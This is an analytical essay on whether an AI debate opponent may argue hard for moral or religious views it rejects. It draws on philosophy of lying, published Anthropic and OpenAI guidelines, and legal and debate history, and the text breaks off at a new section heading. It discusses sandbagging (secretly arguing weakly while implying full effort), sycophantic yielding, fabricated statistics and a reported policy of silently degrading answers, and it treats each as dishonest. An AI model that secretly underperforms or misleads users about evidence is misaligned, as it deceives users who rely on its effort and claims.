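# Should an AI argue hard for views it thinks are wrong when a user asks for a debate opponent?

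## What a user asks for when asking for an opponent

People who want to test a belief sometimes state it to an AI chatbot and ask the chatbot to argue the other side, for one message or for an hour. Companies advertise this use. Anthropic's *Debate practice with feedback*, a sample task for its Claude models, features a user who has a debate coming up and wants to practise "against the strongest possible opponent". This raises no difficulty on most topics, but moral and religious questions are more awkward because the chatbot may have to defend a side it would call wrong if asked directly.

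Suppose a user writes that animal suffering matters morally, asks a model to argue that it doesn't, and tells the model not to go easy. Suppose also that the same model, when asked for its honest view in a fresh conversation, answers that animal suffering does matter. The model has roughly four ways to respond to the user's request. It can argue as well as it is able, make a weak case that the user will refute in two messages, make the arguments but interrupt them every few lines to say it disagrees, or decline.

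The weak argument is the hardest of these to detect, since a user who wins easily cannot tell whether the opposing position was bad or the AI held back. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, permits open refusal but rules out secret underperformance. A user who is refused at least knows what happened, but a cautious rule can exclude many topics. Reboot Foundation's *Pressure Testing Prompt* (2026), a ready-made set of instructions for a chatbot, asks for the strongest opposing case but also tells the model to seek clarification or decline if the position is "highly sensitive, or controversial". Taken literally, that condition covers God, abortion and most other subjects on which people would want to test their views.

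### Four requests that look alike

The request "Make the case that animal suffering doesn't matter" could come from a student who wants to understand the view, a campaigner who needs a leaflet, a novelist writing a speech for a slaughterhouse owner, or the user above, who wants an opponent. The model might write nearly the same paragraphs for all of them, but the requests differ in whose mind the words are supposed to change and what that person agreed to.

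| Request | Whose belief is the target | Who consented | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain a view | Nobody's | The user | The user |
| Write a persuasive text for others | The readers' | The user, but not the readers | The user, until the text is out; after that a reader can only stop reading |
| Play a character | Nobody's, or another character's | The user | The user, by leaving the story |
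| Argue against me | The user's own | The user | The user, at any message |

This section covers only the last row. From here on, a *debate opponent* is an AI that a user has asked to argue against the user's position, for the user's benefit. This excludes a subscription service's chatbot that talks customers out of cancelling, because it argues for somebody else's benefit and nobody asked it to. Requiring a benefit to the user also excludes an AI that merely contradicts them. *DS@GT ARC at Touché* (2026), which describes an automated debate system, includes a prompt that makes helping the user develop their debating skills the model's main goal and tells it "not simply to disagree".

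A request for a debate opponent is easier to defend than a request for a leaflet, because the person who consents also bears the risk, whereas a leaflet puts other people at risk. Consent can change what a model should do. In explaining how its models rank conflicting instructions, OpenAI gives the example of a user who asks to be roasted, whose request generally outranks the default against abuse. But a good argument may change the user's beliefs about the world, which a roast mostly doesn't. Asking for arguments also doesn't mean agreeing to invented statistics. And although the user can stop the debate, stopping doesn't reverse any change that earlier messages made to their beliefs.

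Some requests fit more than one row of the table. A believer might ask the model to play a militant atheist professor, then argue with the professor about their own faith. This is role-play, but the model is also a debate opponent because the user is defending a belief they actually hold. Someone else might ask for a debate opponent and post the output as propaganda, and the model usually cannot detect this.

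### What counts as the model's own view

A *devil's advocate* argues for a position because somebody gave them the role, whether or not they believe it. A *steelman* is the strongest version of a position, put in terms its thoughtful defenders would accept. A devil's advocate can present a caricature instead of a steelman, and an opponent who sincerely holds the position can also present a steelman.

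Anthropic distinguishes a *sincere assertion*, a first-person claim that something is true, from a *performative assertion*, which both sides know is not a direct expression of the speaker's own view. On this account, a persuasive essay that a user asked for is performative, like an actor's lines.

All of this assumes that the model has a view of its own that it can argue against. De Jong, Jacobsen and van Berkel (2025), in *Confirmation Bias as a Cognitive Resource in LLM-Supported Deliberation*, say that language models lack genuine goals, beliefs and social stakes, and that this makes them poor challengers whose arguments feel artificial. They may be right about belief, but the question in this report doesn't require genuine belief. Here, *the model's own view* means the answer a model gives, fairly consistently, when asked sincerely and outside any role. This definition assumes nothing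 about consciousness.

Researchers have to check whether a model holds a view "fairly consistently". Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) did so in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment* before having models argue for and against their own positions. They asked four models 300 subjective questions, mostly moral dilemmas, five times each and took each model's most common answer. They then reworded the questions and kept only the 145 on which no model changed its answer. Losing more than half the questions is weaker evidence against models having views of their own than it may seem, because a single model changing its answer was enough to exclude a question.

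Other results depend heavily on what the experimenter varied. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) tested five recent models on ten pairs of paraphrased dilemmas, and each model gave both versions the same verdict in nine or ten of the pairs. This is encouraging, but the sample is small. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) tested older models on a much larger sample, 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Trivial edits changed 7.5% of the verdicts, mostly within the range of variation found when the models judged the same unedited post more than once. Retelling the story from another point of view changed 24.3%.

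Loaded words can also change which side a model takes. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) asked models political questions in matched pairs that differed in a contested term, such as "undocumented migrants" against "illegal immigrants". The swap reversed the model's side in 16.9% of pairs for seven open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download) and in 4.2% for three closed ones. When the closed models answered in free text, the figure was 1.2%. In the same experiment, every model with enough usable answers shifted towards the user's politics when told that the user was liberal or conservative. This is a bigger problem for debates than loaded wording, because a debate opponent nearly always knows what the user thinks. Anyone who wants the model's own view should therefore get it in a separate conversation, before their own position comes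 up.

The most discouraging evidence comes from Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*. They showed five models pairs of moral violations, drawn from seven categories such as physical harm and disloyalty, and asked which was worse, then swapped the order of the two options. In 26 of 30 comparisons, the swap changed the ranking of the categories or whether the choices formed a consistent ranking at all. The experiment used only the first word-fragment of each answer, which left no room for reasoning, so it captured snap responses. It also tested for a stable ranking of seven categories, which is harder to achieve than a stable answer to one question. The result is good evidence against the idea that a model has a fixed hierarchy of values, but weaker evidence against the claim that a given model reliably answers that animal suffering matters.

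The notion of a model's own view is usable when applied to one model and one question at a time. If a model's answer reverses when the question is reworded, it makes sense to say that the model has no view of its own on that question, so it can argue either side without contradicting itself.

### Four choices inside "arguing hard"

"Should it argue hard?" runs together several decisions that a model, or the company that trains it, can make separately.

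A user who asks for a debate opponent normally specifies which side the AI should take, but only loosely. "Animal suffering doesn't matter" might mean that animals don't suffer in any meaningful sense, or that they do but their suffering carries no moral weight. These claims need different arguments, and a user with firm views about animal minds may learn something only from an argument for the second.

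The arguments can also vary in strength, from a steelman to something weaker. The Reboot Foundation's standard is that counterarguments should be what "a thoughtful, well-informed advocate would say".

The methods an opponent uses are a separate matter. It can rely on evidence, analogy and inference, or it can flatter, fabricate a quotation, or make claims faster than anyone could check them. People confuse strength with method because both can persuade a listener. A *persuasion effect* is the change in a person's stated belief caused by a conversation, usually measured in points on a scale from 0 to 100. You can't tell from the number alone whether a sound argument or a trick produced it. Conversations with models can have lasting persuasion effects, and work that de Jong and colleagues cite found such effects on belief in conspiracy theories.

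The remaining choice is how clearly to mark the debate as an exercise. *Role disclosure* means telling the user that the AI is arguing an assigned side and how it is doing so. *View disclosure* means telling the user the AI's own view on the question. An AI can do either without the other. For example, it might explain that it is presenting one side and leaving out the best replies, without giving its own view.

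Seen this way, the responses at the start of this section look like crude settings of the same controls. Constant caveats label the exercise but weaken the arguments, and one plain sentence at the outset might label it just as well. Deliberately feeble argument reduces strength, often because of a worry that is really about methods or effects. The combination worth debating is one where a model could argue as strongly as it can, keep strict limits on its methods, and clearly label the whole exercise.

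The AI also has to keep to these choices when the user replies. *Sycophancy* is agreeing with or yielding to a user because it pleases them, not because they are right. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) separates excessive praise from sycophantic agreement, in which a model abandons a correct answer to match the user's. More important for debate, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, distinguish changes of answer that only placate the user from those that respond to real evidence in what the user said. A model that could not change its answer in response to evidence would be a worse opponent.

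The opposite fault is *reverse sycophancy*, which means disagreeing with a user because the user expects it, whatever the merits of what they said. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) gives an example in which a user correctly believes that 18 − 12 = 6 and the model answers 5, though this could equally be a plain mistake. Sometimes a model disagrees because it was instructed to. *RedDebate* (2025) describes a system in which several models debate one another to produce safer answers. One of them, a "devil" agent, is prompted to reject the other models' responses regardless of their accuracy, and to keep opposing them even if they improve. That may be useful among models, but a person would learn little from it, because objections that are raised regardless of a position's merits are not evidence against it.

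If the exercise works, the user gains *reflective judgment*, the ability to weigh reasons on a disputed question, justify a conclusion and revise it for good reasons. A persuasion effect does not measure this, because someone can move thirty points on an opinion scale without reasoning any better, or keep the same opinion and understand much more clearly why they hold it.

### Three cases

In case A, a user who thinks animal suffering matters asks the model to argue that it does not matter morally at all, a claim the model rejects. The claim is this broad because a request to defend eating meat might not ask many models to argue for anything they reject. In *Speciesism in AI*, Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues (2025) gave a range of models 1,003 statements that treat animals as lesser because of their species, such as praise for a pigskin jacket. On average, the models recognised 86% of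 the statements as speciesist but judged only 34% morally wrong, so many models do not object to leather or meat.

Not every model keeps to its stated view when a user argues against it, either. Luong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Hold Their Values?*, had seven models state a position on animal welfare and then pushed back for three rounds. On a scale from 0 to 1 for keeping to that position, Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 0.76 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite 0.31. The exact figures deserve little weight, because another model did the scoring and was more generous than human reviewers, who also disagreed among themselves. The pushback appealed to tradition, cost, and doubt about whether the animals feel pain, which are rough versions of the arguments the user in case A wants from the model. A model that gives way to such arguments from a user might also give way after making them itself for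 several rounds, and asking it afterwards what it really thinks would then be a poor check.

In Case B, a Christian asks for the best case for atheism, and an atheist asks for the best case for Christianity. The model may have no stable view on whether God exists, so it may not be contradicting itself by arguing either side. Because the requests mirror each other, comparing the responses can reveal bias. If one user gets a steelman and the other gets a respectful summary full of reservations, the model has favoured a side, even if both responses include claims of neutrality. A change of mind here can also affect a user's family life and friendships, since these may depend on the belief.

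In case C a user asks for a defence of the death penalty. Part of that defence is moral, such as the claim that some murderers deserve to die. Another part is the factual claim that executions deter murder, which researchers dispute. The user knows that the model is playing advocate when it talks about what murderers deserve. It is much less clear that the user will take a claim about murder rates the same way, and they may remember a number after forgetting that the model gave it while playing a role. The model's own view may also be hard to establish in this case, because Anthropic, for one, wants Claude by default not to share its opinions on hot-button political issues.

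## Whether arguing for a rejected view is dishonest

Suppose the model in case A tells one user that animal suffering matters and, an hour later, gives another user ten paragraphs on why it doesn't. A critic could call the ten paragraphs a lie, on the strength of a short argument:

1. Anyone who asserts what they disbelieve is lying.
2. A debate opponent that argues against its own view asserts what it disbelieves.
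3. So such an opponent is lying.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects the conclusion must reject a premise. Philosophers have defined lying and asserting in different ways, mostly with witnesses, actors and cheating students in mind, and their disagreements affect whether arguing for a rejected view counts as dishonest.

### Giving an argument and giving one's word

In 1964 the philosopher Arnold Isenberg defined a lie as a statement made by someone who doesn't believe it, with the intention that someone else will. Under this traditional kind of definition, disbelief alone doesn't make a statement a lie, so an actor isn't lying and the first premise is false as it stands. A debate opponent may still be lying, because arguing as hard as it can against a user who told it not to go easy looks a lot like trying to convince the user.

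Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan's *The Intent to Deceive* (1977) gives a reason to think that arguing for a rejected view at a user's request is not dishonest. On their account, a liar states a falsehood in conditions that, as the liar sees it, justify the hearer in thinking that the speaker accepts it. The liar abuses the hearer's readiness to take their word. A user who picked the AI's side for it has no reason to take its word for the conclusion. If the user ends up persuaded, that should be because the argument looked good to them, and they could have judged the same argument in a book. This is a better defense than saying that the opponent only wants to test the user, since a test and an attempt at conversion can consist of exactly the same sentences, and nobody has a reliable way to read a model's intentions.

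Later philosophers dropped the intention to deceive from the definition of lying, because some lies deceive nobody. Thomas Carson describes a student who cheated and denies it to the dean, knowing that the dean already knows but punishes only students who confess. The student is still lying, and Carson concluded that a liar guarantees the truth of a statement they believe false. Don Fallis, in *What Is Lying?* (2009), proposed that a liar says something they believe false while believing that the conversation has a rule against doing so. Andreas Stokke (2013) argued that a liar says something they believe false and thereby proposes adding it to the common ground, which is what people in a conversation take for granted.

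Under Carson's and Fallis's definitions, a debate opponent who says "animal suffering doesn't matter" isn't lying, because the opponent doesn't guarantee that the claim is true and the user has suspended the usual rule against saying what one believes is false. Stokke's definition is harder to apply, because a debater does press the other side to accept things. The claim probably isn't a lie under that definition either, since neither side in a debate takes the disputed conclusion for granted merely because the other has stated it. But this reasoning doesn't cover everything a debater says. If the opponent quotes a murder rate and the user doesn't challenge it, both will rely on the number from then on, and the user may still rely on it the next day.

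The critic's argument uses "assert" in two senses. If asserting is just stating a sentence in the indicative, a debate opponent asserts things it disbelieves, but so does an actor, without being dishonest, so the first premise is false. If asserting is vouching for a claim, the first premise is roughly true, but the second is false because the opponent doesn't vouch for its conclusion. Gottlob Frege made the underlying point about the theatre a century ago, when he compared assertion on stage to stage thunder. The charge can still apply to particular sentences in a debate speech that the user has good reason to read as vouched for.

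It may sometimes be proper to say something one doesn't believe, even in a way that sounds sincere. In *Norms of Assertion* (2007), Jennifer Lackey imagines Stella, a schoolteacher who believes in creationism on religious grounds but tells her class that humans evolved, because she recognises that the evidence points that way. Fallis's definition seems to make Stella a liar, but Lackey thinks she has done nothing wrong, and many readers will agree. Stella is excused because good evidence supports what she tells the class, so her case supports only a debate opponent that reports real evidence against its own view, not one that makes evidence up.

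Whether or not a language model has beliefs, a user can come away with a false belief about the world or about how the model answers when asked sincerely. The definitions above can also be applied to the model's own view, in the thin sense this report uses. The argument that a model cannot lie because it has no beliefs is too broad, since it would equally excuse a model that gave a patient the wrong dose of a medicine when the right one was available to it.

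### What Anthropic and OpenAI have published

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, dated 21 January 2026 and apparently still current, sets a stricter standard of honesty than most people hold themselves to. Anthropic rules out even white lies, such as telling someone you love a gift you dislike, and wants honesty to function almost as a hard constraint, its term for a rule Claude should never break, whatever its instructions. The standard does not apply to performative assertions, which include those made when brainstorming, finding counterarguments, playing a role, or lying to a user who has asked for a lie. The constitution says Claude "might add a caveat" when the content departs from its considered views, so the caveat is optional.

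Anthropic's position is close to Fallis's, but Fallis looks at what the speaker believes about the rules of the conversation, while Anthropic looks at what both parties know. If a model believes it is performing but the user thinks it is stating its own views, the model isn't lying by Fallis's definition, but Anthropic's exemption doesn't cover it.

Anthropic's rule on deception also depends on consent. The company defines deception as an attempt to create false beliefs that a person hasn't consented to and wouldn't consent to if they understood what was happening. A one-sided speech relies on selective emphasis, which the constitution lists as a way of creating a false impression. But someone who asks for one side understands that they are getting one side, so the speech isn't deceptive under this definition. Anthropic defines manipulation separately, as influencing people through illegitimate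 means that bypass their rational agency, and that definition doesn't mention consent. Anthropic allows emotional appeals if they are accurate and relevant, but it doesn't allow exploiting a psychological weakness or bias. The performance exemption covers assertions, whereas manipulation is a matter of technique, so "argue as hard as you can" is poor evidence that a user has agreed to be manipulated.

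Anthropic addresses argued positions more directly in its system prompts, the standing instructions that precede every conversation in its own apps. Anthropic's *System Prompts* (2026) reproduces the April text for Claude Opus 4.7, which says Claude should not "reflexively" treat a request to defend a position as a request for its own views. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), dated 1 September, states the rule more flatly: a request to argue for a political, ethical or empirical position is a request for "the best case its defenders would make", even where Claude strongly disagrees. Under both versions, Claude should present the result as the case others would make and decline on grounds of harm only for very extreme positions. It must also end its response with opposing perspectives or empirical disputes, even when it agrees with the position it has defended.

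That last requirement goes further than the constitution's optional caveat, and it fits an essay better than a debate. An essay includes the rebuttal once, at the end, but in a forty-message debate the AI could rebut its own case twenty times, which would spoil the exercise. The sensible reading is that a debate is one long response to one request, so the opposing considerations can wait until it finishes, but Anthropic hasn't spelled this out. The system prompts also don't apply to software that other companies build on Claude through Anthropic's programming interface, so a debate-practice app built that way starts from the constitution and whatever its developer adds.

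OpenAI has changed its position on persuasion since it first published its rules, the Model Spec. In 2024, according to the commentary *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, the default behaviours included "Don't try to change anyone's mind", which is hard to reconcile with any request for a serious debate opponent. By February 2025, OpenAI was presenting its revision as a commitment to users' freedom to explore and debate ideas, in *Sharing the latest Model Spec*. TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook* quotes the revision's broad honesty rule as "Do not lie, either by making untrue statements or by omitting important context." A debate opponent omits important context on purpose, so the rule would forbid the role if nothing could override it.

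Under OpenAI's ranking of instructions, a user can override the honesty rule. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* reports that this rule and the rule on presenting any perspective were both user-level defaults in the February 2025 text. In the October 2025 edition, OpenAI (2025) explained that users can override such defaults, but only explicitly. Weaker rules, which the company calls guidelines, can be overridden implicitly by context. For example, someone who asks for a realistic pirate has implicitly overridden the guideline against swearing. OpenAI named requests to debate politics as a case where neutrality conflicts with the free exploration of ideas, and said it preferred to settle such cases with defaults that people can change.

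A user who writes "Argue that executions are justified" is explicitly asking for one side of a dispute, but not for false statements. Under the explicitness condition in OpenAI's scheme, the default against making false statements should therefore still apply to the speech's factual claims.

OpenAI released the latest edition of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. Its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, says the guidance has been reorganised around five values, one of which is honesty and transparency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes that value as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, compared the new text with the old in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026). He found that the hierarchy of instructions is fundamentally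 unchanged and that users can still explicitly override user-level principles. He also thinks the gap between OpenAI and Anthropic has widened, with OpenAI relying on rules of action and Anthropic on character.

Anthropic and OpenAI give a debate opponent much the same permission to argue for views it rejects, but for different reasons. Anthropic treats an argued position as outside the scope of honesty norms as long as both sides know what it is. OpenAI has treated honesty as a default that the user's instruction can override. The difference matters when a user forgets that the debate is an exercise. An instruction normally stands until someone withdraws it, and OpenAI's 2025 text told the model to lean towards assuming that earlier context still applied when it was unsure whether the user had changed the subject. Anthropic's exemption depends on the user's understanding, which can lapse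 even if nobody withdraws the instruction. Anthropic's approach therefore gives a model more reason to notice that a user has forgotten, although the new Model Spec's emphasis on the spirit of instructions may lead OpenAI's models to behave the same way.

OpenAI has also given a reason not to let a model's convictions decide which side it will argue. It wrote in March 2026 that if it trained models to choose which instructions to follow according to its view of what is good for society, it would be adjudicating morality at a very broad level. Anthropic also worries that, because Claude talks to so many people, nudging them towards its own views could have an outsized effect on society. A model that argued well only for what it believed would nudge people indirectly, by making one side of each dispute look better defended.

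### The deceptive weak argument

When a user asks for a debate opponent, the one clearly dishonest response is to argue badly on purpose. A model that is uneasy about arguing for a view it rejects might settle on this as an apparent compromise between honesty and helpfulness.

Anthropic calls this practice sandbagging, which it defines as intentionally giving a lower-quality response while implying that it is the best Claude can do. The user in case A asked for no mercy, so an answer without a warning implies full effort. If the answer is deliberately weak, the user will wrongly believe that the model tried its hardest and that the argument they just refuted is the best case against the moral importance of animals. They didn't consent to either false belief and would object if they found out. When the model argues strongly, by contrast, the user knows it is arguing an assigned side and can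 weigh its reasons accordingly.

A weak argument isn't deceptive if the user knows it is weak, as when a beginner asks for an easy opponent. A model can also say that it will leave out a particular line of argument, or that it won't take the side at all. Anthropic wants Claude to act in such cases as a "transparent conscientious objector", which doesn't require it to give its reasons. A model that tries its best but defends a position badly isn't deceptive under the definition either, though its user gets the same misleading impression as if it had secretly held back.

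In June 2026 Anthropic announced that it would silently weaken some of a model's answers on subjects such as the design of machine-learning chips, to slow research that might lead to AI systems improving themselves. The company estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Willison (2026), a programmer with a widely read blog, objected to a model that "silently corrupts its replies", and noted that Anthropic soon dropped the policy after an outcry from researchers. The same objection applies to an AI that secretly argues badly in a debate, since a user who knows that some answers are secretly bad has less reason to trust any of them. However, a company might have better reasons for secrecy about dangerous research than about animal ethics.

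OpenAI's new text gives another reason not to argue weakly out of kindness. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI warns that a model that "privately decides" what someone really wants undermines human agency by substituting its own judgment. A model would be doing this if it went easy on a believer because it thought they would be happier keeping their faith. It could instead raise the concern openly and let the user decide whether to go on.

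### When the user stops treating it as a performance

The defence so far depends on both sides knowing that the AI may not believe what it argues. This is easy at the first message, because the user has just asked for a debate opponent. Mowshowitz, whose own code forbids nearly all lying, makes an exception for playing devil's advocate. *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework* lists it alongside jokes and games such as Diplomacy, in which the players have agreed to lie. He says a joke may rest on a falsehood, but the teller must correct it within a few minutes. A debate can go on for hours and need not end with a correction.

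Over several days, a user can lose track of the fact that the AI is playing a role. Someone who asked for an opponent on Monday may, by Wednesday, have gone from rebutting the arguments to asking the AI what follows from them. If they ask, "So what should I tell my daughter about eating meat?", an answer given in the role would seem like sincere advice. The user hasn't withdrawn the original request, but they have stopped treating the replies as performance, so by Anthropic's definition the exemption for performance no longer applies. A model can't know for certain what the user is thinking, but a request for advice about their own life is a fairly reliable sign that they want a sincere answer.

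The model can also lose track of its assigned role. OpenAI notes that some ChatGPT conversations grow too long for the model to process, so the software drops older messages first, and the user may not know which ones remain. If the request for a debate opponent is dropped, the remaining text shows only the model arguing, apparently in earnest, that animal suffering doesn't matter. The model could then keep arguing with no record that the position was assigned. Anthropic inserts a reminder into long conversations to help Claude keep to its instructions, which addresses this general kind of forgetting. A debate app could do better by storing the assigned side outside the conversation and showing it on the screen throughout.

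Sometimes the user breaks off and asks, "Do you really think that?" A debater can say this scornfully as part of the contest, but the user may also be asking sincerely. If the question is sincere, an in-role "Of course I do" is a lie by any definition above, because the user has stepped outside the debate, wants to know what the AI actually thinks, and will rely on the answer. Anthropic's account of honest answers within a framework supports this. Claude can explain what a tarot card means without discussing whether tarot works, and one reason this isn't deceptive is that the user can always ask Claude directly what it thinks about tarot. The permission to speak within the framework would make little sense if Claude answered that direct question from within it too.

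Claude can answer truthfully without revealing an opinion, since Anthropic lets it keep its views to itself. It can honestly say, "I'm arguing the side you gave me, and I'd rather not give my own view on this." The rules for commercial personas are similar. A business can give Claude another name and personality, but cannot have it claim to be human to a user who sincerely asks. If Claude can't tell whether a question is sincere, it should treat it as sincere, because a mistake would only add one out-of-role sentence to the debate.

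The transcript may also reach people who never agreed to the debate. If a user posts the ten paragraphs from case A without the first message, readers see an AI explaining why animals don't matter, with no sign that it is playing a role. The model hasn't lied to its user. Anthropic's honesty principles concern Claude's own assertions, and the company assesses help with deceiving third parties under its rules on harm. Most of the blame belongs to whoever cropped the transcript, but the wording of the speech affects how easily this happens. Phrases such as "a defender of this view would answer" within the text survive copying even when a label at the top is cropped out. One or two in a long answer are probably enough without becoming tiresome, and they satisfy Anthropic's instruction to frame the argument as other people's case.

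### Murder rates and what a role can cover

The moral half of the defence in case C is clearly not dishonest. The opponent can argue that a state which refuses to execute murderers fails to take their victims seriously, even if it rejects this when asked sincerely, because the user knows that the opponent was assigned its conclusion.

Suppose the opponent adds that "research shows each execution prevents eight murders". The figure comes from the economist Isaac Ehrlich, who estimated in 1975 that each execution in the United States may have prevented about eight murders. Other economists immediately disputed his methods. In 2012 a committee of the US National Research Council reviewed the decades of studies that followed and concluded that they are not informative about whether capital punishment raises, lowers or doesn't affect homicide rates. A model that has this information and still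 writes "research shows" misleads the user about the evidence, and playing a debate opponent doesn't excuse that.

The user knows which conclusion the model is defending for the sake of argument, because they chose it. But if the model makes thirty factual statements, the user can't tell which are false without researching every one. So a user who agrees to hear a case for the death penalty hasn't agreed to be misled about homicide.

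An opponent can still report, truthfully, that Ehrlich reached his estimate in 1975, and build on it. It can argue conditionally that if executions deter even a few murderers, then people who oppose the death penalty are choosing the lives of the guilty over those of the innocent. It can leave the National Research Council for the user to bring up, since the user asked for a one-sided case, but it should give a straight answer if the user asks whether the estimate has held up. It can't invent a study, present a discredited result as settled, or misreport what a critic said. Under Anthropic's prompt for Fable 5.1, Claude should flag any specific figure or name it can't verify at the point where it states it, and should avoid persuasive content that attributes fictional quotations to real public figures.

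The other cases also mix positions with factual claims. In case A, "animals' pain carries no moral weight" is a position, while "fish have no pain receptors" is a false factual claim. In case B, an atheist who asks for the case for Christianity should hear the strongest argument from the historical sources, with the dates that scholars give them. Users can also permit false statements. Someone training to spot bad statistics could ask for a speech with five invented figures hidden in it and the answers at the end. Both sides then know that the speech contains falsehoods, and the answers identify them. The user has to request this explicitly, and "don't go easy" isn't enough.

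Lawyers drew a similar boundary long ago. Barristers in England and Wales work under the cab-rank rule, which requires them to take a case within their competence whether or not they like the client or the cause. In 1768, James Boswell asked Samuel Johnson whether feigning warmth for a client damages a lawyer's honesty. Johnson answered that it is "properly no dissimulation", because everybody knows the lawyer is paid to do it, and that a lawyer no more carries the habit into ordinary life than a paid tumbler walks down the street on his hands. His first reason is the same appeal to shared knowledge that philosophers of language formalised two centuries later.

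The legal profession limits what lawyers can say for a client. A barrister must not knowingly or recklessly mislead the court. If a client confesses privately but pleads not guilty, the barrister can still argue that the prosecution has failed to prove its case, but can't put forward a story that the confession shows to be false. The American Bar Association's model rules also forbid trial lawyers to state a personal opinion on the justness of a cause. In London in 1840, François Courvoisier, a valet on trial for murdering his employer, confessed to his barrister, Charles Phillips, during the trial. Phillips continued the defence, and critics accused him for years afterwards of having assured the jury that he personally believed Courvoisier was innocent. Phillips denied it, but neither side thought such an assurance would have been acceptable. A debate opponent that says "and I sincerely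 believe this" to strengthen its case is doing what Phillips's critics accused him of.

The comparison with barristers has a serious weakness. A barrister can argue only one side because another barrister argues the other, before a judge experienced in hearing such arguments. The user of a debate opponent has to be both opposing counsel and judge, against a system that can draw on far more information than they can. The comparison therefore supports separating the role from personal belief and banning false facts, but it gives much weaker support for leaving out inconvenient evidence when the user is in no position to supply it.

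### The quarrel over debating both sides

American teachers of public speaking had a similar dispute. Intercollegiate debate tournaments commonly required each team to defend the season's proposition in some rounds and attack it in others. The proposition for 1954–55 was that the United States should diplomatically recognise the communist government of China. At the height of the anti-communist campaigns associated with Senator Joseph McCarthy, the military academy at West Point, the naval academy at Annapolis and teachers' colleges in Nebraska refused to let their students argue for it.

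Some of the resistance was political fear, but Richard Murphy, a professor of speech, gave the opposition an ethical argument in *The Ethics of Debating Both Sides* (1957). He held that debate is a form of public speaking and that a public statement is a public commitment. He thought students should study and discuss a question until they know where they stand, and then defend that position. In his view, someone who argues for recognition in the morning and against it in the afternoon treats their own word as worthless. Murphy did not object to studying the other side thoroughly, only to advocating it in public.

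Nicholas Cripe replied in the same journal that year with *Debating Both Sides in Tournaments Is Ethical*. As the title indicates, he thought Murphy was wrong about tournaments. A judge scores tournament debaters on skill, and nobody present mistakes the debate for a citizen's appeal to the public. In 1966 Dennis Day went further and argued that debating both sides can be a duty. He reasoned that a democracy decides well only if somebody presents every serious argument fully and forcefully, so a debater may be obliged to argue an unpopular case when nobody else will.

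Cripe's reply is enough to answer Murphy in the case of a debate opponent, because a private conversation with one person, who assigned the side, is even less like a public commitment than a tournament round is. Murphy's principle applies more strongly once the words are shared outside the conversation, which is another reason to care about cropped transcripts. Day's argument is broader than it needs to be to defend a debate opponent, since it would justify publicly advocating views one doesn't believe, to audiences who haven't asked for it.

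Murphy also worried about what the practice does to the speaker, and this worry is harder to dismiss. Students who learn to argue any position may end up with no convictions of their own. A loosely similar concern applies to AI. Anthropic reports that training Claude in even quite narrow behaviour often has broad effects on the model's understanding of who it is. Its example is a rule to always recommend professional help, which might teach a model that it cares more about covering itself than about the person it is talking to. A company could reasonably wonder whether training a model to argue hard for positions it rejects would weaken its commitment to the positions it holds. But the same reasoning counts against alternatives such as training a model to lose debates on purpose, which might teach it that deceiving users for their own good is acceptable. That seems a worse lesson than arguing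 a side in a declared role.

Ronald Walter Greene and Darrin Hicks returned to the controversy in *Lost Convictions* (2005), a history sceptical of both camps. They argue that the defenders won by separating speech from conviction. Students no longer had to be committed to what they said, and learned instead to commit themselves to debate as the proper method for reaching decisions. Greene and Hicks say this served Cold War liberalism, since a country that let its students argue for recognising communist China could present itself as freer than its enemies. They argue that the practice shapes people and that its ideal, a citizen who can detach from any belief in order to examine it, is contestable, but they don't accuse debaters of lying. The Christian in case B might find this persuasive. For some believers, faith is a loyalty, and agreeing to treat it as a proposition with a case on each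 side is already a concession. That is a reason for an AI not to push debates on people who haven't asked for them, but it doesn't make an AI opponent dishonest to someone who has.

### Publishing what one doesn't believe

Philosophers have recently debated whether researchers may publish conclusions they don't believe. Alexandra Plakias argues in *Publishing Without Belief* (2019) that nothing is intrinsically wrong with publishing a philosophical argument without believing its conclusion, and that the consequences give no compelling reason to forbid it. Haixin Dang and Liam Kofi Bright (2021) defend a similar position for science. They argue that a field makes progress partly because researchers put forward bold results before the evidence justifies confidence in them, so the norms for ordinary assertion shouldn't apply to a paper's main conclusions. Wesley Buckwalter disagrees and argues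 that researchers should believe certain claims they publish.

If Plakias is right, a debate opponent is easy to defend, because the user is told that the AI disbelieves its conclusion, while journal readers usually aren't told when an author does. Buckwalter's norm, even if correct, gives little reason to object to the opponent, because it concerns contributions to a shared record that strangers will rely on. Both are arguing about conclusions, and nobody in this literature defends making up data. That fits the distinction between whether the death penalty is just and how it affects the murder rate.

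Philosophers disagree so widely, and with people so evidently as capable as themselves, that it may be irrational for them to believe their own controversial views. In *Philosophy Without Belief* (2019), Zach Barnett argues that they can still defend those views sincerely. He imagines a team working on a logic problem, where each member works alone and the majority's answer counts. Suppose you reach one answer, then hear a teammate you know to be more reliable vote for the other. If you had to bet, you should bet on the teammate's answer, but you should still vote for your own, because the team does better when its members contribute independent judgments. Similarly, a philosopher can sincerely defend the view that seems right when they set the disagreement aside, even if they don't believe it all things considered.

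The opponent in case A can't be sincere in this way. It thinks, after looking at the reasons, that animal suffering matters, so its honesty in arguing the contrary depends entirely on the user knowing that the side was assigned. In case B, a model might find several arguments on each side of the question of God's existence strong without settling on either conclusion. It could then truthfully tell the Christian which arguments for atheism it finds hardest to answer, and tell the atheist which arguments for God's existence it finds hardest to answer, without taking a side.

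## What a strong opponent is good for

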